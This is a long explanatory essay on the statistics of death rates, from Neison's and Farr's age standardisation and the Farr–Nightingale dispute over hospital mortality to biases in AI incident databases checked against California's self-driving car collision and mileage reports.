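Neison's objection does not prove that Manchester was as healthy as Rutland. If Rutland's average needed a correction like Hereford's, and Manchester's needed one like Sheffield's, about eight years of the 21-year gap between their labourers would remain. This estimate is rough because the corrections are for whole populations and nobody knew the ages of living labourers in either place. Green and colleagues made a fairer comparison for 2010–12, using age-adjusted death rates for people aged 16 to 74. Each occupational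 group had a lower death rate in Rutland than in the four northern towns. Among men, however, Rutland's lowest occupational group by then had a higher death rate (421 per 100,000) than the highest occupational group in Liverpool (271 per 100,000).

Chadwick partly conceded in April 1844, when he asked for better returns of the ages of the living to correct the ages of the dead. Others kept using average age at death for decades. The *Report on the sanitary condition of the City of London* for 1855–56 put it at about 52 for clerks and 48 for soldiers, sailors and policemen. Few men remain soldiers or policemen into old age, so few can die old in those jobs, however safe the work is.

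### Direct and indirect standardisation

Neison proposed two remedies, both of which divide the population into age groups. He seems to have worked them out over Christmas 1843, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014). In the formulas below, *i* is an age group and Σ means "add up over all the age groups". The place under study has *n*ᵢ people in group *i*, with a death rate of *r*ᵢ. A standard population, such as the whole country, has *N*ᵢ people in that group, with a death rate of *R*ᵢ.

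Direct standardisation applies the death rates of the place to the ages of the standard population:

directly standardised rate = Σ(*N*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ) ÷ Σ*N*ᵢ

The result is the crude death rate the standard population would have if it faced the local risks. Neison applied the method to average age at death, recalculating each district's average as if its population had the same age distribution as London's.

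Indirect standardisation applies the standard death rates to the ages of the place. This gives the number of deaths to expect there if its risks were merely standard, and the analyst compares it with the number that occurred:

standardised mortality ratio = Σ(*n*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ) ÷ Σ(*n*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ) = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

A ratio of 1 means the place has as many deaths as expected for the ages of its residents, and a ratio of 1.2 means it has 20 per cent more.

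Suppose the mill town really does become more dangerous, and its death rate for children under five rises from 70 to 100 per 1,000. It now has 251 deaths a year. At the cathedral town's rates it would have 206, so its standardised mortality ratio, which is the indirect method, is 1.22. The direct method, with the cathedral town as the standard, gives the mill town a rate of 25.4 per 1,000, which is 1.13 times the cathedral town's 22.4. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the extra danger falls on children, and the indirect method gives children more weight by using the mill town's population, which has more of them.

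The indirect method is often the only practical one, because it needs only the total number of deaths and the ages of the living. In 1851 Neison used it to study heavy drinkers. His records covered 6,111.5 person-years, in which 357 people died. At the general population's death rates, 110 would have died, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths was 3.25. But each place's ratio reflects its own mix of ages, so the ratios of two towns are not strictly comparable.

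### The Danish doctors

Neison's calculation allowed for age, but heavy drinkers may also have differed from other people in income or housing. In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard showed how much another such difference, place of residence, can matter. He compared deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870 with the number expected from the death rates of men of the same ages, once using rates for the whole country and once using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside.

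| Where the doctors lived | Person-years | Deaths | Expected from national rates | Expected from rates for that type of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 7,127 | 108 | 98 | 156 |
| Provincial towns | 9,556.5 | 159 | 143 | 183 |
| Countryside | 4,213.5 | 74 | 60 | 53 |
| Total | 20,897 | 341 | 301 | 392 |

The doctors had 341 deaths. National death rates give an expected number of 301, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.13 and medicine looks like a dangerous profession. Death rates for each type of place give an expected number of 392, so the ratio is 0.87 and doctors look healthier than other men. Chance would rarely produce either gap, so a statistical test could have supported both conclusions.

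The conclusion reverses because doctors spent about 80 per cent of their person-years in Copenhagen and the towns, where men in general died at higher rates. Expected deaths calculated from national rates are therefore too low. Comparing doctors with their neighbours, as the second calculation does, is a better test of whether practising medicine is dangerous. But the overall ratio still combines opposite results, since doctors had 31 per cent fewer deaths than other men of their ages in Copenhagen and 40 per cent more in the countryside.

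Westergaard advised dividing the data until another division no longer changed the result. This is sensible, but each division leaves smaller groups, in which chance plays a larger part. The table also does not record income, and differences in income may explain the doctors' advantage in Copenhagen.

### The healthiest districts as the standard

The choice of standard also affects how many deaths seem preventable. National death rates are a poor standard, and the Public Health Act's figure of 23 per 1,000 was close to the national rate. Farr instead used the 63 districts, out of more than 600 in England and Wales, whose crude death rates were at most 17 per 1,000 a year. He called these the healthy districts and calculated their death rates at each age for 1849–53.

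In the Registrar-General's supplement for 1851–60, Farr applied the healthy districts' death rates to the populations of 30 large town districts, including Liverpool, Manchester, Leeds and parts of London. At those rates the town districts would have had 384,590 deaths in ten years, but they had 711,944. The excess was 327,354, or nearly 33,000 deaths a year, and about 62 per cent of it was among children under five. Farr wrote that the excess "may be justly ascribed to the unfavourable sanitary conditions" of the towns.

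This was a large improvement on comparing crude rates, which would have made the towns look healthier than they were. The crude rate was 28.0 per 1,000 in the towns and 17.5 in the healthy districts, a difference of 10.5. But the towns had more young adults, so at the healthy districts' risks their crude rate would have been 15.1, and the fair difference was 12.9. In a stationary population, the healthy districts' risks would have produced a rate of 20.4, so even the famous figure of 17 was low partly because the population was growing.

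Real people were already living at the death rates Farr used as his standard, so nobody could dismiss it as imaginary. But his conclusion about sanitary conditions assumed that these were the only difference between Liverpool and a rural district. William Ogle, his successor, rejected that assumption in the Registrar-General's supplement for 1871–80. He believed that poverty, drink, crowding and unhealthy trades accounted for most of the difference between districts, and that sanitary authorities had little power over them. By his own account, only occupation was easy to study statistically, so neither man had measured how many lives better drains and water would save. Farr's total is good evidence that there were excess deaths in towns, but much weaker evidence of what caused them.

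Using the healthiest existing places as the standard also treats their remaining deaths as unavoidable. At the healthy districts' rates, about 40 of every 1,000 children under five died each year. Farr's method counted none of these deaths as excess, and it would have missed any harm that affected the healthy districts as much as the towns.

A standard can also go out of date. One medical officer's report in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* collection compares London's death rates in 1881–90 with those of the healthy districts in 1849–53, for lack of newer material. An old standard is useful for tracking progress, but it is too lenient as a test of what a city could achieve if the healthiest places have since improved.

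### The quarrel over the weekly figures

Although Neison had published his remedies in 1844, the GRO continued to issue crude rates for towns every week and quarter. The list covered 10 large towns at first, 12 by 1866 and 18 by 1874. To get an annual rate, the office multiplied a week's deaths by 52 and divided by an estimate of the population. Newspapers printed the results, and many readers took them as a ranking of how healthy the towns were.

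The GRO's publicity campaign depended on quick figures, and corrections took time and clerical labour. Medical Officers of Health, the doctors whom local authorities employed to watch over their districts, had an obvious reason to question the rankings when their own towns ranked badly, but they also had local knowledge of hospitals, workhouses and new housing that the clerks in London lacked. A 1997 article by the historian Graham Mooney connects the way Victorians measured sanitary progress with public health doctors' efforts to establish themselves as a profession.

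In 1874 Henry Letheby, president of the London officers' association, attacked the published rates. The GRO defended them in its weekly return of 31 October by comparing them to interest, which a lender can quote as an annual rate even if the borrower pays weekly. Rumsey, a doctor from near Cheltenham, replied that deaths do not build up evenly as interest does. Portsmouth's "annual" rate was 13 per 1,000 when calculated from that one week's deaths and 18.3 when calculated from the previous quarter's, while its rates for the full years 1867 to 1871 had ranged from 19.3 to 23. Rumsey was not hostile to the GRO, since he had been Farr's friend for forty years and had dedicated the book to him. But he was campaigning for a national network of scientific health officers and a yearly census, and every fault he found in the figures helped his case.

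Some death rates looked too low because they were based on overestimates of the population. In 1858 and 1859, people in Bradford assumed that the town had about 130,000 inhabitants, partly by counting approved building plans and assuming that each new house would hold as many people as the old ones. The 1861 census found 106,203. In Liverpool, the medical officer's estimate was 28,000 too high. Local people had made these overestimates, so better local knowledge did not always produce better figures.

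Deaths in institutions caused larger errors in small areas. Stapleton, a group of villages near Bristol, had an apparent death rate of nearly 33 per 1,000 in the 1850s, worse than most industrial towns. It also contained two large workhouses and a lunatic asylum, which took in people from Bristol and Clifton. When a local doctor named Symonds removed the deaths in those buildings from later figures, the rate fell to between 13 and 15. Rumsey admits that this went slightly too far, because a few of the dead had been local people. In Gloucester, the doctors who traced such deaths to the patients' home parishes changed the city's rate by only 1 to 1.6 per 1,000. Farr had acknowledged the problem in 1864 and written that only local inquirers could correct it properly. (The death rates of the hospitals themselves were the subject of a separate dispute.)

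Migration was harder to account for because it could raise or lower a town's death rate. Farr held that newcomers lowered it because most were at the healthiest ages. Whitehead, a Manchester doctor, argued that migration made manufacturing towns look worse than they were, because young couples arrived and had babies while prosperous people retired elsewhere and sent their children away to school. Both effects were real, and determining which was larger required a calculation.

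Ogle made that calculation in the 1885 supplement, applying the same national death rates at each age to the urban and rural populations of England and Wales. If town and country had been equally healthy, the towns would have had a crude death rate of 20.4 per 1,000 and the country 22.8. The mix of ages therefore favoured the towns, and correcting for it made most industrial areas look worse. Lancashire's rate rose from 25.2 to 26.9, while Norfolk's fell from 19.8 to 17.5. Local officers had been right that crude rates were unfair, but the unfairness had generally helped the towns.

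Correcting for age could not account for people who moved because they were ill. Rumsey describes young women who left their villages to work as servants in wealthy places such as Clifton, where women outnumbered men by 73 per cent. Many went home when they became seriously ill. Those who died there were counted among the village's deaths, even if they had caught the disease in town. Their departure partly explained Clifton's low female death rate of 15.4 per 1,000.

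The GRO gradually adopted the main corrections. Ogle introduced routine direct standardisation in the Registrar-General's report of 1883, with the 1881 census as the standard population. From 1885 the office assigned deaths in institutions to the districts where the dead had lived, as the London County Council's medical officer explained in his report for 1894. The medical officer then multiplied each crude rate by a factor to adjust for age and sex. One such factor is the national death rate divided by the rate a place would have if its inhabitants died at national rates for their age and sex. By Ogle's figures, it would be about 1.04 for the towns as a whole and 0.93 for the countryside.

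Crude rates were less misleading for a single place over time, because its mix of ages usually changed slowly. London's death rate was 17.3 per cent higher in 1866–75 than in 1886–94, and the council's medical officer attributed only 2.5 percentage points of that to changes in the population's age and sex makeup. It took much longer to get reliable data for Chadwick's comparison between classes. In 1887 Noel Humphreys, Farr's former assistant, wrote that there was still practically no trustworthy information on the death rates of different social classes.

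## The dispute over hospital death rates, 1863 to 1864

Farr also published death rates for hospitals, which led to a dispute over which denominator to use. In 1863 Florence Nightingale reprinted his figures from a recent annual report of the Registrar-General in the third edition of *Notes on Hospitals*. She was famous for her work in army hospitals during the Crimean War. She now wanted to rebuild civilian hospitals, preferably away from city centres, because she believed crowding and stale air were killing patients.

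| Hospitals | Patients on 8 April 1861 | Deaths in 1861 | "Mortality per cent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 in London | 4,214 | 3,828 | 90.84 |
| 12 in other large towns | 1,870 | 1,555 | 83.16 |
| 25 in counties and important provincial towns | 2,248 | 886 | 39.41 |
| 30 others | 1,136 | 457 | 40.23 |
| 13 naval and military | 3,000 | 470 | 15.67 |
| 2 infirmaries in Margate | 241 | 31 | 12.86 |

*100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* (Iezzoni, 1996) is the most detailed account of the dispute. Its summary compares London's 90 per cent with 13 per cent in rural hospitals, but the 13 per cent is the figure for the two infirmaries in Margate, a seaside town. The figure for the county hospitals was 39 per cent, so London's was a little over twice as high rather than seven times as high.

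### A year's deaths and one day's patients

Farr divided the deaths in 1861 by the number of patients present on 8 April, which he took as the average for the year. London's figure therefore means about 91 deaths a year for every 100 occupied beds. Nightingale explained this correctly, writing of "very nearly every bed yielding a death in the course of the year". But the column was headed "Mortality per Cent. on Inmates", and a hasty reader could conclude that nine in ten patients had died.

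Most London patients went home alive. When the Statistical Society of London divided deaths by the number of patients treated, the result for the general wards of 14 London hospitals was 9.7 per cent, according to Iezzoni. The two figures differ so much because several patients used each bed in the course of a year:

deaths per occupied bed per year = deaths per patient × patients per bed per year

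Farr gave the average stay at St Thomas's Hospital in London as 39 days. With stays of that length, one bed serves about 9.4 patients a year, and if 9.7 per cent of them die, there are 91 deaths a year for every 100 beds. The close match with Farr's figure is partly luck, because the average stay in the Society's 14 hospitals was 30 days, which would give about 118 deaths per 100 beds, and Farr's 24 hospitals were a different group. Still, an annual death rate of about 90 per cent measured against beds is compatible with a rate of about 10 per cent measured against patients treated.

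### The critics

The argument took place in London's medical journals, and Iezzoni found no mention of it in the indexes to *The Times*. In January 1864 an anonymous reviewer in the *Medical Times and Gazette* praised much of Nightingale's book but compared Farr's calculation to "a hundred apples divided by fifteen red herrings". The reviewer wanted to divide a year's deaths by that year's admissions or discharges. Timothy Holmes, a London surgeon, pointed out that Farr's method gave one hospital a death rate of 130 per cent. John Bristowe, a London physician, applied the method to recoveries and got rates between 899.5 and 953 per cent.

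These examples prove that Farr's figure is not a patient's chance of dying, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, but not that his division is invalid. An ordinary town death rate also divides a year's deaths by the population at one time. Most of a town's residents stay all year, so the result is close to a resident's chance of dying that year. A hospital's patients change many times a year, so the same division gives a figure far from a patient's chance of dying. Bristowe accepted that Farr understood his own figures, but was certain that most readers did not.

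The critics also objected that the hospitals treated different kinds of patients. Another anonymous writer contrasted apple-cheeked farm labourers, who probably had rheumatism and sore legs, with the sickly mechanics of Soho and Southwark. Bristowe argued that Farr's rates depended almost entirely on how ill the patients were, how long they stayed and how many passed through each bed.

Bristowe and Holmes had good evidence for this from their survey of the country's hospitals for the medical officer of the Privy Council. Iezzoni reports that many provincial hospitals explicitly refused people who had tuberculosis or fevers or were already dying, while city hospitals took everyone. This would make city hospitals look worse by either method of calculation, but nobody had the records to work out how much of the gap it explained. Standardisation could have allowed for differences in age and disease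 if all the hospitals had recorded both in the same way.

The leading critics worked at city hospitals, the kind that came out worst in the table, so they had reputations to protect. Nightingale had a building programme to promote. These interests help explain why the argument became so heated, though they don't show who was right. Bristowe called it an "unfounded and mischievous delusion" to think that Farr's rates measured how unhealthy a hospital was.

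### The replies

Nightingale had anticipated much of this. She warned in her book that hospitals differ in their patients' ages, diseases and condition on admission. She called it "most fallacious" to compare hospitals with death rates of around 13 to 15 per cent and those with rates of 83 to 90 per cent by mortality alone, because the first group admitted people with minor ailments. She also argued that a hospital's purpose was to restore health quickly, so a fair comparison needed the proportion of patients who recovered and the time they took. Yet just before these warnings she had described the differences between London, the large towns and the county hospitals as "quite reliable", and declared the country-town hospitals by far the healthiest. If many of those hospitals refused the most dangerous cases, her warning applied to them too.

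Farr replied in the *Medical Times and Gazette* in February 1864. He called the usual method, deaths divided by cases, "less correct, but more common", and objected that it ignored time. Patients usually entered hospital some way into an illness, and many left before it was over, so a hospital that kept its patients longer recorded more of their deaths. This made it unfair to compare St Thomas's, where the average stay was 39 days, with two Dublin hospitals where it was 27.

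This objection to the usual method is sound, but Farr's method does not solve the problem. If a patient goes home two days before dying, the death is left out of the numerator whichever denominator is used. A better remedy is to follow every patient for the same period, such as 30 days from admission, and count deaths wherever they happen. Iezzoni mentions this as a modern practice. In 1864 it would have required hospitals to trace discharged patients.

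Farr also said that there would be few disputes if hospitals accurately reported how many patients they treated and how many of them died. Nightingale had made the same complaint in her book. She knew of incurable patients who were discharged from one hospital and died within a day or two of being admitted to another, which lowered the first hospital's death rate and raised the second's. She had asked everywhere for records, but almost none were fit for comparison.

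Her figures on surgery support this. Of three large hospitals, one attributed 25 per cent of its deaths after operations to typhoid or hectic fever (a persistent fever common in wasting illnesses), while the other two attributed none. The three hospitals attributed 27 per cent, 2½ per cent and less than 1 per cent to shock. Some of this variation may have been real, but Nightingale suspected that surgeons were using the same words for different things.

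Bristowe and Holmes's own survey also found that hospitals counted deaths differently. Most included people who were dead on arrival, but many did not, and some left out anyone who died within 24 hours of admission. The critics' preferred method relied on these counts, so it could not produce a fair ranking either.

### Two hospitals with 100 beds

Two invented hospitals, each with 100 beds that are always full, illustrate the difference between the two methods. Hospital A treats acute illness and has a rapid turnover of patients, while Hospital B takes chronic cases and keeps them for months. A bed-year is one bed occupied for one year.

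| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions in a year | 1,000 | 250 |
| Deaths in a year | 90 | 13 |
| Average stay | 36.5 days | 146 days |
| Deaths per 100 bed-years | 90 | 13 |
| Deaths per 100 admissions | 9.0 | 5.2 |

A looks almost seven times as deadly as B by Farr's method, but 1.7 times as deadly by the critics' method. The results differ because each of A's beds serves four times as many patients as each of B's.

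Deaths per admission show a patient's chance of dying in one of these hospitals, which matters to someone deciding whether to enter. Deaths per bed-year show how quickly deaths occur among the patients present, which is useful for planning the nursing or investigating a danger that grows with each day on the ward. The denominator has to fit the question, as it does with clinical AI, where an analyst may divide by the number of patients or the number of uses.

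The two rates can rank the hospitals in opposite orders. If B had admitted only 130 patients, its 13 deaths would be 10 per 100 admissions, which is worse than A, but still 13 per 100 bed-years, which is better than A.

Farr's rate can also make a hospital look worse when it improves. Suppose A discharges its patients in half the time, with the same 1,000 admissions and 90 deaths. It now fills only 50 beds on an average day, so its rate doubles to 180 deaths per 100 bed-years, although nobody's chance of dying has risen. This is a problem for Nightingale, who thought that hospitals should restore patients to health as quickly as possible.

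Neither rate shows whether a hospital harms its patients. A's 90 deaths might be fewer than if the same patients had been treated at home. Nightingale wrote that facts like Farr's had led many people to think that a poor patient would probably do better at home, but Farr's table had no data on people treated at home.

### Why epidemiologists defend Farr's figure

Epidemiologists now distinguish between a risk and a rate. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2012), in *Incidence rates in dynamic populations*, explain that a risk is the share of a fixed group, such as everyone who had a certain operation in 2005, that dies within a stated period. It must therefore lie between 0 and 1. A rate based on person-time, which suits a population whose members come and go, can be greater than 1 because its value depends on the unit of time.

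Person-time can be calculated without knowing how long each patient stayed. If about 4,214 patients are present on every day of a year, they add up to about 4,214 person-years, even if no patient stays for more than a month. Farr could therefore use a count from one day, 8 April, as the denominator for a whole year. But that day may not have been typical. If the hospitals had 10 per cent fewer patients that day than on average, the published rate was 11 per cent too high.

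Vandenbroucke (2003), in *Continuing controversies over "risks and rates"*, defends Farr and Nightingale against Iezzoni on these grounds. A rate of 90 deaths per 100 patient-years is the same as 1.73 per 100 patient-weeks, but the smaller number would probably have caused less outrage. Nightingale had already dealt with a more extreme case at Scutari, the main British hospital in the Crimean War. Cohen (1984), in *Florence Nightingale*, reports that the annualised death rate there in February 1855 was 415 per cent of the patients present. That is about 32 deaths during the month for every 100 patients in the hospital. The deaths amounted to 42.7 per cent of the cases treated.

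Farr counted patients rather than beds, so he also avoided an error that worried some of his contemporaries. In 1865, the surgeon Fleetwood Buckle refused to publish death rates per bed because they would make country hospitals with many empty beds look too healthy.

Person-time suits Nightingale's theory that foul air harmed patients while they lay in it, because the harm should then increase with time on the ward. But total deaths are a poor numerator for testing it, since many patients were dying of the illness or injury that had brought them in. Nightingale thought that diseases caught in hospital, such as erysipelas (a skin infection) and pyaemia (a form of blood poisoning), were a better test. In one small country hospital, 24 patients caught erysipelas in nine months and eight died, most of them after minor injuries or operations. Hospital infection rates later combined her numerator,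 infections caught in hospital, with Farr's denominator, person-time. Vandenbroucke notes that the US Centers for Disease Control promoted infections per admission until the early 1980s but was using person-time by the early 1990s.

Vandenbroucke is less convincing in likening infections per admission to a country's deaths divided by its births, at least if the comparison extends to hospital deaths. The Statistical Society, with Farr as its treasurer, published death rates for 1863 using this denominator:

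admissions + patients at the start of the year − patients at the end

This equals the number of patients who left or died during the year. Dividing deaths by it gives the share of completed stays that ended in death, which is close to what a patient would want to know. Farr's rate was also valid, but the critics were right that it needed a clearer label and that neither rate could rank hospitals with such different patients.

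### Nightingale's uniform forms

Better records would have let anyone calculate both rates, and Nightingale had already designed forms to collect them, with help from Farr and several hospital doctors. Nightingale's 1861 paper *Hospital Statistics and Hospital Plans* lists the seven items that each hospital was to report every year:

1. patients in hospital on the first day of the year
2. patients admitted
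3. patients recovered or relieved
4. patients discharged uncured, for misconduct or at their own request
5. deaths
6. patients in hospital on the last day of the year
7. average length of stay

Each item had its own sheet, with diseases listed down the side and ages across the top. The average number of patients present gave Farr's denominator. A hospital that was always full could estimate this average from the first and last days, while other hospitals could divide the number of daily diets issued in a year by 365. The average of admissions and departures, including deaths, gave the critics' denominator. Because the sheets recorded age and disease, they would also have allowed fairer comparisons between hospitals with different patients.

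The International Statistical Congress adopted the forms at its London meeting in July 1860 and recommended making them known to governments, as the journal article *The Amenities of Statistics* (1861) records. *200 Years Since the Birth of Nursing Informatics?* (Betts and Wright, 2020) describes a meeting at Guy's Hospital in June 1861 which agreed that London's hospitals should register patients in a standard way, publish yearly statistics and use the forms as far as possible. By 1863, St Bartholomew's and the London Hospital were using the forms.

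The forms never came into general use. Betts and Wright, following a 1913 biography of Nightingale, attribute this to the labour and cost of collecting the data and checking that they were uniform. Cohen adds that the forms were too complex and used Farr's classification of diseases, which many pathologists rejected. Nightingale told an audience in Dublin in 1861 that the classification was "confessedly beset with difficulties", but she preferred to use the Registrar-General's list rather than wait for everyone to agree.

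These explanations are compatible. A small hospital needed seven sheets a year, but a very large one might need four sets, or 28 sheets. The Congress also wanted hospitals to keep separate records of many other things, including the habits of patients' parents and the dimensions of ward windows. It could only recommend all this. Each hospital had to do the work itself, but much of the benefit depended on other hospitals doing the same, and a hospital that expected to compare badly had little reason to volunteer.

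Nightingale also tried a second set of forms, for surgery, on 811 operations, but the Royal College of Surgeons reported against them, for reasons that Betts and Wright could not establish. St Bartholomew's did more than most hospitals because James Paget, a surgeon there, persuaded it to revise its forms. According to McDonald (2021), in *Florence Nightingale and Statistics*, the wider project had no lasting results, although Nightingale later told Paget that his hospital's statistics were the best.

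## AI incident databases compared with self-driving car reports

Two of the best-known public records of harm from AI, the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely mainly on news stories. Neither records how much people use AI, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a record against a better one, because companies have to report the cars' crashes to the authorities and, in California, the miles the cars drive.

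### How a harm gets into a database

Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group those about the same event into one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it had 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, most of whom had come across an article and passed it on.

The monitor belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant ones. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents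 and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit over the same event months later can enter as a new incident, and the larger total therefore does not prove that the monitor misses less.

The AI Incident Database has stricter rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and a harm or near miss that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. A study that finds a pattern but no identifiable events goes into a separate category, "issues".

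These rules suit an archive of events, but they exclude diffuse harms almost by definition. In the first section's hypothetical country, most of the users who suffered the outcome would have suffered it without the product, so no single case would pass the editors' test.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before a harm enters an incident database: someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. If half of the remaining harms were lost at each step, only one in 64 would enter the database. In practice the share varies enormously. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American customer may easily be included, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear.

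*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' published risk disclosures and warns that relying on the media over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. Coverage also depends on an outlet's politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning US outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity, while left-leaning ones wrote about hate speech from systems trained on far-right sources.

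*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies two further biases that probably change over time and so can distort trends. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering ordinary failures. These biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses such data more cautiously, tracking the share of coverage that each of 14 themes receives. This share is a fair measure of attention, but it can fall while the harm itself grows.

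### Six phases and three corrections

In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Abraham and colleagues tested whether statistical corrections could make news-based counts more useful. When governments had to act on incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies helped by naming the phase an epidemic had reached. The paper proposes six such phases for a type of AI harm.

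| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, though cases may exist |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases increase faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level and controls have little effect |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe results |
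| Rare, mitigated | Cases are few and mild, and controls work |

A harm can also move backwards, for example when a safeguard stops working.

Before assigning phases, the method makes up to three corrections, which roughly match the ways reports can rise without any rise in danger. First, analysts use past delays between incidents and reports to estimate how many recent incidents have yet to be reported. If 80 per cent of incidents are usually reported within two months, eight known incidents from two months ago become an estimated ten. Second, they divide the number of incidents by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven.

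The third correction is for media attention. The analysts use a regression to estimate how much incident counts rise and fall with Google searches on the subject, then subtract that variation from the counts. This could remove too much, because a real surge in harm also makes people search. Abraham and colleagues applied the correction to deepfakes but not to self-driving cars, arguing that bursts of coverage after crashes were too short to bias the record.

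Fixed rules then assign each month a phase based on how far its figure is from the series average and whether the three-month trend is upward.

### The test on self-driving cars

The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 media reports. It had no such incidents in 57 per cent of months. The average delay between an incident and a report was 170 days. The fitted delay curve implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for much of that average.

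California's official record is much fuller. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. In the months both records cover, the database never had more than four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month reporting lag raised the correlation only to 0.20.

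Abraham and colleagues then assigned phases to each series separately. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months. Some matches would happen by chance, so they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The agreement expected by chance was 9.7 per cent. This is the sum, over all phases, of the share of months in that phase in one series multiplied by the share in the other.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

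kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the news-based phases were almost useless as a guide to the official ones.

The low overall agreement makes the database look slightly worse than it is. The paper counts 85 shared months, although the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. In 46 of the 85, the database had no incidents and was labelled "no evidenced occurrence". The official series never received that label, so those months could not match. In the other 39, the two agreed 13 times, where chance would give about eight. That is still poor, and recording no incidents in 46 months, in a state with regular collisions, is itself a serious failure.

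The official phases are also an imperfect standard because mileage data covered only December 2020 to November 2024, so the comparison used collision counts for much of the period. It shows that news reports did not track the number of collisions, but not how well either record tracked the danger per mile.

Much of the disagreement comes from one event. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its reported collisions, which had been six to eight a month, fell to nearly none. But risk in the news-based series rose slightly over the next six months, because the suspension attracted so much coverage. This is also a good reason to suspect that the news-based data on cars needed a correction for media attention.

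### What the experts added

The paper concludes that experts should interpret the statistics, much as a health agency declares an outbreak. Abraham and colleagues had no independent panel and read the incident reports themselves. They left out Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and therefore that the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven.

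From this reading, the experts picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. The paper says these identify two of the most important breaks in the official data. The nearest breaks its software found in that data were in December 2021, six months before Cruise's expansion, and August 2023, two months before its withdrawal.

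Knowing which companies were on the road clearly helped the readers, because it let them make sense of a withdrawal that had been misinterpreted in the statistical analysis. But this is weak evidence for expert panels in general, because the readers were also analysing the official data for the same paper, so the test was not blind. They also assumed that the cars were not getting more dangerous, so their method could not have discovered that they were. The paper acknowledges that it found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A proper test would give outside experts only the news reports, for several technologies, and compare the dates they identified with official records they had not seen.

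### Miles driven and the human baseline

Miles work well as a denominator because each one is an opportunity to crash, vehicles record them automatically, and human crash rates can be measured in the same unit. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The AI Incident Database had 39 incidents in that time, or 1.67 per million miles. The count was flat and the rate fell slightly, but chance could easily explain the fall. The rate also includes some incidents from outside California, although all the miles were driven there.

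National reporting is less complete. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes that occur while an automated driving system is on or within 30 seconds of its use. These include crashes in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs towing or there is specified property damage. The federal reports do not include mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from industry figures.

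| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to NHTSA | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated autonomous miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Crashes nearly doubled, while the crash rate fell by more than 40 per cent. The 2025 mileage depends on the market share of Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, which the paper took as the average of 49 per cent (its share of miles) and 68 per cent (its share of crash reports). A company's share of crashes is a poor guide to its share of miles unless all companies crash equally often per mile. Using only the 49 per cent figure gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using only the 68 per cent figure gives about 7.5, so the rate fell in either case. NHTSA also narrowed its rules in June 2025 to count minor crashes only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, which may explain part of the fall.

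Comparing these cars with human drivers is harder, because the federal reports include minor bumps that most people would never report to the police, and one crash can generate several reports. The figure of 5.4 is therefore not directly comparable with the national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles given by Abraham and colleagues, even though it is more than twice as high. Waymo (2023) argued for comparing only crashes that human drivers would typically report. Its cars had two such crashes in their first million miles without a human driver. The comparison should also adjust for road type, traffic, pedestrians, weather and time of day, which could all affect crash rates. A company has an obvious interest in how analysts make these adjustments.

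Waymo's latest comparison covers about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. As in indirect standardisation, Waymo compares the actual number of crashes with the number expected at the crash rates of average human drivers in those areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than expected, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about three instead of 58.

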